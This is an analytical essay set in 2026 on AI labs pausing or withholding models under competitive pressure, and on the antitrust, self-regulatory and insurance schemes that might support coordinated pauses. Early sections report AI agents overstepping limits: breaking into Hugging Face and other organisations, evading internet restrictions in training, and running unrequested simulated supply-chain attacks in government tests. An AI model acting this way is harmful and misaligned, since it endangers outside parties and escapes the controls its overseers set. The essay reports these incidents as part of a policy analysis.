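The pauses in August followed accidents. OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, after finding that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the pause covered training meant for deployment and lasted two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

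Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. The company halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Two close rivals were holding back at about the same time, but each had its own accident to investigate, so this isn't evidence that they were cooperating.

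Other labs kept releasing models. Meta released one two days before Grok 4.6. Anthropic and OpenAI soon resumed, with Anthropic releasing Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and OpenAI beginning to release GPT-6 Astra two days later. The pauses may have delayed these models by a few weeks, but outsiders may not notice a delay if a lab never announced a release date.

### GPT-6 Astra and its cyber features

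OpenAI warned on 7 August that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reported that the company had paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at that level. Its 2025 framework required it to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after the 7 August warning.

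The public version of OpenAI's Astra refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities. OpenAI could therefore keep most of the advantage of moving first while reducing the danger.

A lab that cares only about profit might also remove hacking features. In the worked example, a lab gained $3 billion by deploying and expected to lose $0.6 billion from an accident. If hacking features brought in a tenth of that gain but accounted for three-quarters of the risk, removing them would cost the lab $0.3 billion and save it $0.45 billion in expected losses.

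Restricting what users can ask for doesn't fully deal with an agent that attacks someone on its own initiative. Britain's government-run AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported that in 29.2 per cent of runs, the agent completed an attack nobody had asked for on a target outside its task, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were simulated, and the filters might have stopped some of them. The increase still matters because customers have little reason to punish this kind of rare harm to outsiders.

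### Amodei's call for a slower pace

On 12 September, nine days after Astra's release, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI was advancing much faster because it had begun to help build its successors, and the Hugging Face breach had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought every frontier lab should act as if the breach had happened to it.

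Amodei proposed three steps. First, each lab would let outside evaluators work inside it, with roughly an employee's access, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law required it. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian countries.

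Amodei said that coordination would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is true at least of the business that labs take from each other. But he thought that if American labs slowed down by more than their lead over China's, Chinese projects would overtake them.

The heads of three rival labs endorsed the essay within hours. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after publication and that Altman agreed about ninety minutes later. That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

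The lab leaders committed to much less than this agreement suggests. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, and Altman said OpenAI would adopt the same approach. Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Under his version, a lab could still use a doubtful agent internally, where rivals would find it hardest to notice. Neither Musk nor Hassabis committed his lab to anything in his statements that day.

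Amodei wrote in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators inside the lab. This was an easy first step because such evaluators don't slow a lab down. They could still be useful by giving labs an early view of each other's systems, which helps firms keep to a slower pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, the essay was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to control. President Trump dismissed the safety concerns as a hoax, according to Business Today. His dismissal made the second step harder, since Amodei thought some forms of coordination would need government support.

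Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, so the release didn't break a promise. But it shows how little effect the endorsements had in the short run.

Meta delayed Muse for several months over safety and security. Zuckerberg rejected an industry-wide slowdown, but he could claim to have waited longer than some labs that supported one. The delay's effect on Meta's competitive position is hard to separate from the company's general difficulty in catching up.

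### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. It reports that OpenAI responded by stopping the run and pausing other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

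OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the clearest case so far of a lab withholding an agent it had doubts about.

The decision came at a bad time commercially. In early September, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had scored GPT-6 Astra at 53 on its intelligence index. By the end of the month, it had scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. OpenAI therefore gave up a chance to respond to a rival that had just moved ahead, at least on that index.

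Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, two days after the news about GPT-6.1, and restricted access at first. It didn't wait to see whether Argon had a similar fault, though it can't have built the model in response to the news and may have chosen the date long before. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and claimed first place for the last of them on an index of coding agents.

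These releases suggest that OpenAI lost ground by waiting. They don't show how many customers it lost, or whether GPT-6.1 would have kept them. OpenAI kept selling its existing model, which must have limited the damage.

### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. He wanted better alignment and protection against theft of the model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes him as saying that no safety incident had caused the delay and that it would last longer if he wasn't satisfied by January.

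Amodei called a six-week delay in pretraining Anthropic's next model "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up almost half of it. But Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, so the company could recover some of the lost time.

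Anthropic used the time for safety. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months and was moving more than 100 others. UA.News reports that Anthropic had also fixed over 18,000 internal security vulnerabilities.

Outsiders cannot easily verify the delay. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic never published the original start date and alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. But the blog accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because the company had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus on 26 October, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, although it had put the general release of some newer models on hold until it could detect misuse better.

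Anthropic also began a trial in which it waits 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic wants everyone to wait four to six times as long as it is currently prepared to wait alone. The difference is a rough indication of how much competition reduces a lab's restraint. Anthropic may also have started with a short period because this is an experiment, so competition may not explain the whole difference.

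OpenAI's leaders responded within hours. UA.News reports that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence. This was another plan for the industry, not a promise to match Anthropic's delay.

### Did the labs resist competition?

These events can be read as evidence that competition didn't stop labs from holding back, or that they held back only briefly and after incidents, with each lab acting alone.

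| Episode in 2026 | Did an incident prompt it? | How long did it last? | Did rivals hold back too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos held back | None cited | About four months | No sign of it |
| OpenAI's training pause, August | Yes | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Anthropic, after its own incidents |
| Anthropic's training pause, August | Yes | Several weeks | OpenAI, after its own incidents |
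| GPT-6 Astra's cyber limits | No, its tested abilities did | No end date | No sign of it |
| Meta's Muse delay | None cited | Several months | No sign of it |
| OpenAI's training pause, September | Yes | No end date | No sign of it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | No, internal tests did | No end date | Google announced a model two days later |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | No, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | OpenAI made a different proposal |

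Labs have sometimes held systems back without an incident to prompt them. Mythos was already on hold months before the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 because of its own tests. Still, the breach may have made everyone more cautious. Amodei named it as one of the two things that convinced him to call for a slower pace, so an accident at a rival contributed even to Anthropic's delay in November.

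The median model leads for seven weeks, so a two-week delay is fairly brief, at under a third of that time, but a four-month delay is more than twice as long. Anthropic was probably able to accept the longest delay because it was several months ahead when the delay began. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 is better evidence of a lab accepting a competitive loss, because OpenAI was behind when it made that decision.

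The claim that labs acted alone holds up best. In these episodes, no lab made its own delay conditional on a rival's, and none penalised a rival for going ahead. In February, Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested no company could slow down by itself without regulators' help. Anthropic and OpenAI have since shown that a lab can slow down alone for a few weeks or months, but they haven't shown that it can do so for long enough to fix a difficult fault while its rivals keep improving.

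The record probably also makes the labs look more cautious than they are. A company has good reason to announce that it held back a dangerous model, but little reason to announce that it released one despite its doubts. Even if labs had ignored warnings as often as they heeded them, outsiders would mostly have heard about the warnings they heeded.

### Other reasons to hold back

Some labs may have lost less by delaying models because they were short of computing power. Clubic reported in May that Anthropic had planned to grow tenfold a year, but its revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of about eightyfold in the first quarter. A company growing that much faster than planned may not have enough chips to offer its largest model to everyone. This could help explain the delay of Mythos, though it wouldn't explain why a lab would shelve a model as close to release as GPT-6.1.

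Legal exposure is a more plausible motive for OpenAI. Its agents had broken into another company and probed government websites, and a Senate inquiry was under way. If OpenAI had kept running similar agents unchanged and they had attacked someone else, its lawyers would have struggled to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

Anthropic's share listing gave it reasons both to be cautious and to appear so. Its prospectus warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue. Eleven days after its shares began trading on 19 November, Amodei publicly presented its six-week delay as an example for other labs. The shares rose about 7 per cent that morning. Tech Trenches notes that index funds also had to buy them that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, but they evidently didn't consider it a serious loss.

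Some critics suspect that the labs want rules to protect them from new competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argued that regulation aimed at labs with large legal teams would let the existing leaders write the rules and shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker. Calling for regulation could serve that purpose at little cost to a lab, but withholding a finished product is an expensive way to make the same argument, so this theory explains the essays better than it explains the shelving of GPT-6.1.

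Amodei thinks competition can spread good practice. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that candidates may name such a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, and that a lab which leads by example is still racing and draws others into the race. Amodei's method is likely to work best for precautions that are easy to copy, such as publishing a safety policy. A six-week delay is harder to copy because the rival would also lose six weeks.

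## Antitrust law and bodies that could punish a member

Labs that want to jointly hold back agents they have doubts about face a legal obstacle that nuclear utilities mostly escaped. Antitrust law protects competition, and utilities with territorial monopolies had little of it, so customers lost no better offer from a rival if INPO persuaded their utility to close a reactor for repairs. An agreement among competing labs to delay their agents does deprive customers of something, because one of the labs might otherwise have released its agent.

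Labs can't legally get around this by creating territories of their own. If OpenAI agreed to sell only to the public and Anthropic only to businesses, neither could take the other's customers, and much of the first-mover gain would disappear. But the utilities got their territories from state governments, whereas companies that divide a market by private agreement commit one of the clearest violations of American antitrust law.

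### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade", so it applies only if at least two companies have agreed on something. OpenAI did not break it by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra on its own, and hoping that others would follow would not have changed that.

Courts condemn some agreements whatever the companies' reasons for making them. Lawyers call these illegal per se, and they include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements case by case under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm.

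A joint slowdown looks a lot like an agreement to limit output. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, contrasts a promise to slow development together with a promise to invest together in safety research while each lab sets its own timetable. The research promise would be much easier to defend, but it wouldn't stop anyone from releasing an agent whose safety is in doubt.

Under the ancillary-restraints doctrine, companies may restrict competition between themselves if the restriction is reasonably necessary to a larger, legitimate joint project. Suppose two labs build a shared facility for testing agents, and each promises not to release an agent during its two weeks of tests. A court would probably weigh that promise under the rule of reason, because the facility would be pointless without it. The doctrine would not cover a bare agreement to release nothing before the spring, because that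 agreement isn't part of a larger project.

Courts have also made exceptions for industries that can't exist without some agreement between competitors. Football teams, for example, have to agree on the rules of football. This analogy doesn't help the labs much, since they have been selling agents for some time without any agreement.

### Safety as a defence

The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to careless designs and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is beneficial, so anyone who thinks their industry should be an exception has to persuade Congress.

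The labs would be making almost the same argument as the engineers. The most detailed analysis of the labs' position is *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), by Nicholas Felstead, a lawyer at the Center for Law & AI Risk. It suggests that a court might be more sympathetic to the labs because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from them. But a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired an engineer. The labs would do better to stress how narrow their agreement was. The engineers had banned price competition on every project, whereas labs could limit a pause to agents that had failed a particular test.

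The European Commission has penalised companies for agreeing not to compete on a public benefit. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. They and Daimler had the technology to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, but had agreed not to compete on doing so. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission accepted some of what the companies' engineers had discussed, such as standardising the filler neck through which drivers top up the cleaning fluid.

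The carmakers' agreement set a ceiling on how clean a car would be. Labs that agreed on a minimum standard of safety, and left each other free to exceed it, would face less legal risk. Some risk would remain, because even a minimum standard can delay a product.

### The more effective the pause, the greater the legal risk

In 2023 the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for coordinated pausing. Labs would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the other labs, which would stop work on similar models until someone had found adequate precautions.

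*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines four ways to arrange a pause. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low. If the labs sign a contract with each other, they face a considerable risk that a court will condemn it outright. If each lab signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, the risk is somewhere in between, because one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work. If a law requires the pause, antitrust is no obstacle.

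Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause effective, such as verification and penalties for defectors, are also good evidence that the labs have an agreement. Self-policing requires these same features. The labs can reduce their legal risk by giving up the ability to punish each other, but then a lab could defect without penalty.

In the 1930s American dress manufacturers formed the Fashion Originators' Guild to stop others from copying their designs. The Guild sent shoppers to inspect stores, held hearings, fined members who broke its rules and refused to supply stores that sold copies. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against it, partly because it acted as a kind of private government. If AI labs persuaded chip makers to cut off a rival that had released a doubtful agent, the penalty would be severe, but courts may see it as a boycott like the Guild's.

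Even a penalty written into a contract between the labs might be unenforceable. Suppose each lab deposits $10 billion with a bank and forfeits the money if it deploys during a pause. If the labs catch half of all violations, the expected penalty is $5 billion, about twice the $2.4 billion needed to deter the lab in the earlier example. But a lab that broke the agreement could argue in court that the agreement was illegal from the start.

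Customers can sue for three times their losses. If 20 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a two-month slowdown makes the service worth a tenth less to them, they lose $80 million and can claim $240 million. That isn't much for the largest labs. In the worked example, each lab expected to lose $1.6 billion a round if all five raced, so labs that believed those figures might accept the risk of being sued. But business customers could add much larger claims, and the Justice Department can prosecute the most serious violations as crimes, with prison sentences of up to ten years for individuals. The risk of prison may worry an executive more than the damages.

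### The lawsuit over "pacing the frontier"

AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google within about a week of Amodei's essay. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, they allege that the companies broke the law by publicly agreeing to slow down together. The plaintiffs say this made their subscriptions less valuable. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. This is sensible because antitrust law generally protects companies that lobby the government together, even for rules that would hurt their competitors.

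The plaintiffs' main difficulty is showing that there was an agreement. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that it isn't enough to allege that competitors behaved alike. The rival lab heads committed to little by endorsing the essay, and the companies kept releasing new models, which is evidence against an agreement to withhold better AI.

OpenAI's comments three days after the essay may be more useful to the plaintiffs. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. He said the three companies didn't need an antitrust waiver and compared their work to safety cooperation between airlines, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Airlines share reports of near misses, but they don't agree to cancel flights. Meetings between the AI companies are lawful if they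 only concern how to test an agent. If the companies also discussed when to release one, the records of those meetings could become the plaintiffs' best evidence.

The case has advanced only a little. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and to move the claims against it to private arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By mid-November the judge had refused to separate the company from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). This decision was procedural and gives little indication of whether the companies did anything illegal.

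The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law with the Justice Department, is also investigating several labs. But Axios described that inquiry as being about AI safety, and it began before Amodei called for a slower pace.

### Whether Congress should exempt the labs

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would give AI companies a narrow antitrust exemption. It covers information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to copy American models. According to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Schiff's office, companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action and would bear the burden of proof. Price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts would remain illegal.

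The bill would do much more to help labs warn each other than to help them police each other. The summary lists only the sharing of information and assistance as permitted, so a lab's lawyers couldn't safely assume that a joint delay would be allowed. Boycotts would stay illegal, so a body that cut off a disobedient member could still be taken to court. In June, Representative Bob Latta, who sponsored the House version, had proposed a broader exemption. His proposal, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would also have covered companies that exchanged information or assistance solely to coordinate strategies for reducing these risks through delay.

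By September the bill had become part of the annual defence bill, according to an unnamed person cited by NDTV Profit. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. Congress had still not passed the defence bill in early December, so the labs could not yet rely on any exemption. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported at that time that the final text could appear within days.

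Felstead's 2025 paper offers Congress and the antitrust agencies several other options. One is to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. Members that notify the government face actual damages instead of triple damages. The act doesn't cover agreements that restrict the supply of a product, so Felstead suggests an exception for pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.

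Another option is to copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange warnings about hacking without antitrust risk. But Congress let that law nearly expire and then extended it only until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Labs could hardly build a permanent body on an AI exemption if it were equally short-lived.

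The agencies could also act without Congress. In 2000 they published guidelines on cooperation between competitors, but they withdrew them in December 2024. They have since opened an inquiry into possible replacements, which could explain when the agencies would tolerate a pause. A lab can also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to the lab's plan. Just Security notes that such reviews often take months, which is too slow if labs have just discovered a dangerous fault.

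Most of the antitrust experts consulted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption and thought guidance would be useful. But guidance doesn't bind customers or state attorneys general, and the plaintiffs who sued in September were customers. If the labs are mainly afraid of private lawsuits, only Congress can give them much reassurance.

The case for an exemption is that antitrust law deters even cooperation that courts would eventually allow, because a lab's lawyers have to consider years of litigation as well as the chance of losing. Just Security argues, for example, that fear of antitrust law has kept American labs from coordinating their response to foreign companies that distil their models, even though coordination is in all the labs' interests.

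Critics argue that an antitrust exemption could protect a cartel. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for one, and that the companies seemed to want barriers to keep out challengers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. David Sacks, the former Trump official, made a similar accusation when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down by themselves. Some smaller technology companies also worry that an exemption would strengthen the largest labs, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

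These critics have a point even if everyone involved is sincere. Labs spend enormous sums trying to keep up with each other, so a truce would save them money even if AI were harmless. They would also gain from blocking a rival's successful agent, safe or unsafe, as in the worked example.

Sacks's challenge is less convincing. A lab that would gladly wait if its rivals did may still lose too much by waiting alone, so its refusal doesn't prove it is lying about the danger. A better safeguard against a cartel would be to stop the labs from deciding when to pause. Independent evaluators could apply a published test, and a government agency could end any pause that lasted too long. These conditions would also make the scheme harder to use against a newcomer with a safe product.

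### Promises and standards

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 carries little antitrust risk because it doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop AI. But joining is voluntary, and the accord itself sets no penalty.

A signatory could still be penalized for falsely claiming to follow the accord. The FTC enforces a federal law against deceiving customers, and shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them. But these penalties are for lying, so a lab that openly withdrew from the accord and released a doubtful agent the next day would avoid them.

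The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that six large technology companies belong to, has a similar weakness because it can expel only its members. It has helped them share safety information, but SpaceXAI is not a member, and neither are any start-ups, according to Just Security.

Standards could be somewhat more powerful. Organisations that write technical standards already have the same legal protection as joint research ventures, so a standards body could define how labs must test an agent before release and withhold its certificate from labs that fell short. Going without a certificate might have little effect on a lab, or the lab might lose most of its sales if large customers and insurers refused to deal with uncertified labs. The effect of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be just as uncertain, unless a law made its standards compulsory.

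### A supervised body like FINRA

Securities law solved the antitrust problem by putting the industry's self-regulatory bodies under government supervision. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their telephone links to a Texas broker. The exchange had not given him a hearing, and no government agency had the power to review its decision. In 1975 the Court upheld the exchange's fixed commissions, which would otherwise have been illegal price-fixing, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised them.

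FINRA has the same protection. Its own examiners inspect brokers, and the SEC can overturn its penalties. Congress could require every AI developer above a certain size to join a similar body. Labs would pay for it and supply much of its expertise, and a federal agency would supervise it.

Fines the size of FINRA's would be too small to deter frontier labs. FINRA's largest was $57 million, against the trading app Robinhood in 2021. The worked example requires an expected penalty more than forty times that. The power to suspend or expel a member is much stronger. If a lab with $60 billion of annual revenue had to stop selling for three months, it would lose $15 billion in sales. Even if the body caught only one violation in four, the expected loss per violation would be $3.75 billion in sales. Only part of that would be profit, but the lab would probably also lose some customers permanently.

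A suspension might not deter a lab that expected to gain a permanent lead, which was worth far more in the model. The body would then also need the power to stop the lab from using the agent internally. That would require inspectors inside the lab, since customers and competitors wouldn't notice a violation.

Supervision can also delay punishment. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. That delay may be fair to a broker, but an AI agent that is attacking other companies' computers could do a lot of damage in a few weeks. An AI industry body would need a supervising government agency that could act within hours.

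The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, could create such an agency. It would license outside organisations to assess AI developers, and the commerce secretary could suspend a company's development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A company that disobeyed would face civil or criminal penalties. The word "imminent" would limit this power, because a doubtful agent with a 2 per cent chance of causing an accident might not qualify. That leaves a role for an industry body that could step in earlier.

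The bill may change considerably. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers that month, and that Trahan was reworking the bill to add audits of AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte had not yet agreed to her changes.

Even a supervised body with the power to expel members can overlook serious misconduct. FINRA and its predecessor repeatedly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage without discovering his fraud. A frontier lab may be harder to examine than a broker, because there is no agreed method for proving that an agent is safe.

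### A compulsory insurer

Trout would require AI developers to carry insurance and wants the labs to own a specialised mutual that would insure them, as nuclear utilities own NEIL. The insurer would send engineers to inspect the labs, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. Because no lab subject to the law could operate without insurance, a refusal would work like an expulsion.

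Higher premiums alone would probably not stop a lab from deploying. If an accident had a 2 per cent chance of happening and would do $100 billion of harm to outsiders, on top of the losses the lab already counts, a fair premium would be $2 billion. The lab in the worked example would still come out $0.4 billion ahead by deploying. The insurer would have to cover more than $120 billion of harm to change the lab's decision. The American nuclear industry's liability scheme, by comparison, covers about $16 billion.

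The insurer would also have to estimate the risk correctly. If it thought the chance of an accident was 1 per cent, it would halve the premium. Insurers normally learn from past claims, but there have been no AI accidents on this scale.

Refusing cover would be a large enough penalty, but the insurer might be reluctant to impose it, as NEIL apparently was at Peach Bottom. A mutual owned by a dozen AI labs might find it even harder to shut down one of its owners, especially if that lab paid a large share of the premiums.

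The opposite danger is that the labs could use their insurer to keep out a competitor. American law exempts much of the insurance business from antitrust rules if states regulate it, but doesn't exempt boycotts. It would be safest to let a lab that is refused cover appeal quickly to a regulator, or buy cover from another insurer that meets the same standards.

| Scheme | Who must join | Who inspects | Largest penalty | Could it exceed the gain from defecting? |
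|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody | Outside auditors | None in the accord | No |
| Voluntary standards body | Nobody | Certifiers | Loss of a certificate | Only if customers or insurers insist on certificates |
| Frontier Act, as introduced | Nobody joins; developers' duties depend on size | Licensed outside assessors | Suspension of development; civil or criminal penalties | Yes, but only for imminent catastrophic risks |
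| Body like FINRA | Every large developer, by law | The body's examiners | Expulsion | Yes, if it can also stop internal use |
| Compulsory mutual insurer | Every developer the law covers | The insurer's engineers | Refusal of cover | Yes, if it dares to refuse |

The accord is the only one of these schemes already in place, and it has the weakest penalty. The schemes with the strongest penalties would all need an act of Congress.

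### Labs outside the scheme

An American body could not inspect a lab in China or expel it. Congress could forbid American companies to buy from Chinese labs that refused inspection, which would protect the members' sales at home. The ban would not protect their sales in other countries, or stop an AI agent from a Chinese lab from causing an accident that damaged AI's reputation everywhere.

Members could still hold back for a month or two without losing most of their usual lead over Chinese models, but Amodei acknowledges that a much longer pause could erase it. The Banks-Schiff bill might let them pause slightly longer, because labs that shared information about distillation would be harder to copy.

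If the risk from each agent is low, an outsider's release is a poor reason for a member to deploy too, as the earlier model showed. Losing customers to the outsider is a more serious problem, and it grows with the length of the pause.

Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run it. Once thousands of people have copies, no organization can withdraw the model, and an insurer can't monitor what they do with it. Any inspection would have to happen before publication. American law could require such an inspection of Meta, which has published models in this way, but not of DeepSeek.

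Small developers could also escape inspection if membership depended on size. A rule based on training costs could miss a model as cheap to train as DeepSeek's. A rule based on what a model can do would cover more small developers, but some might struggle to pay for inspections, which is the barrier to entry that Ferguson fears. Fees that rose with revenue would lower that barrier. Because the largest labs have the most to lose from an accident at any lab, they would have some reason to pay for inspecting the smallest.
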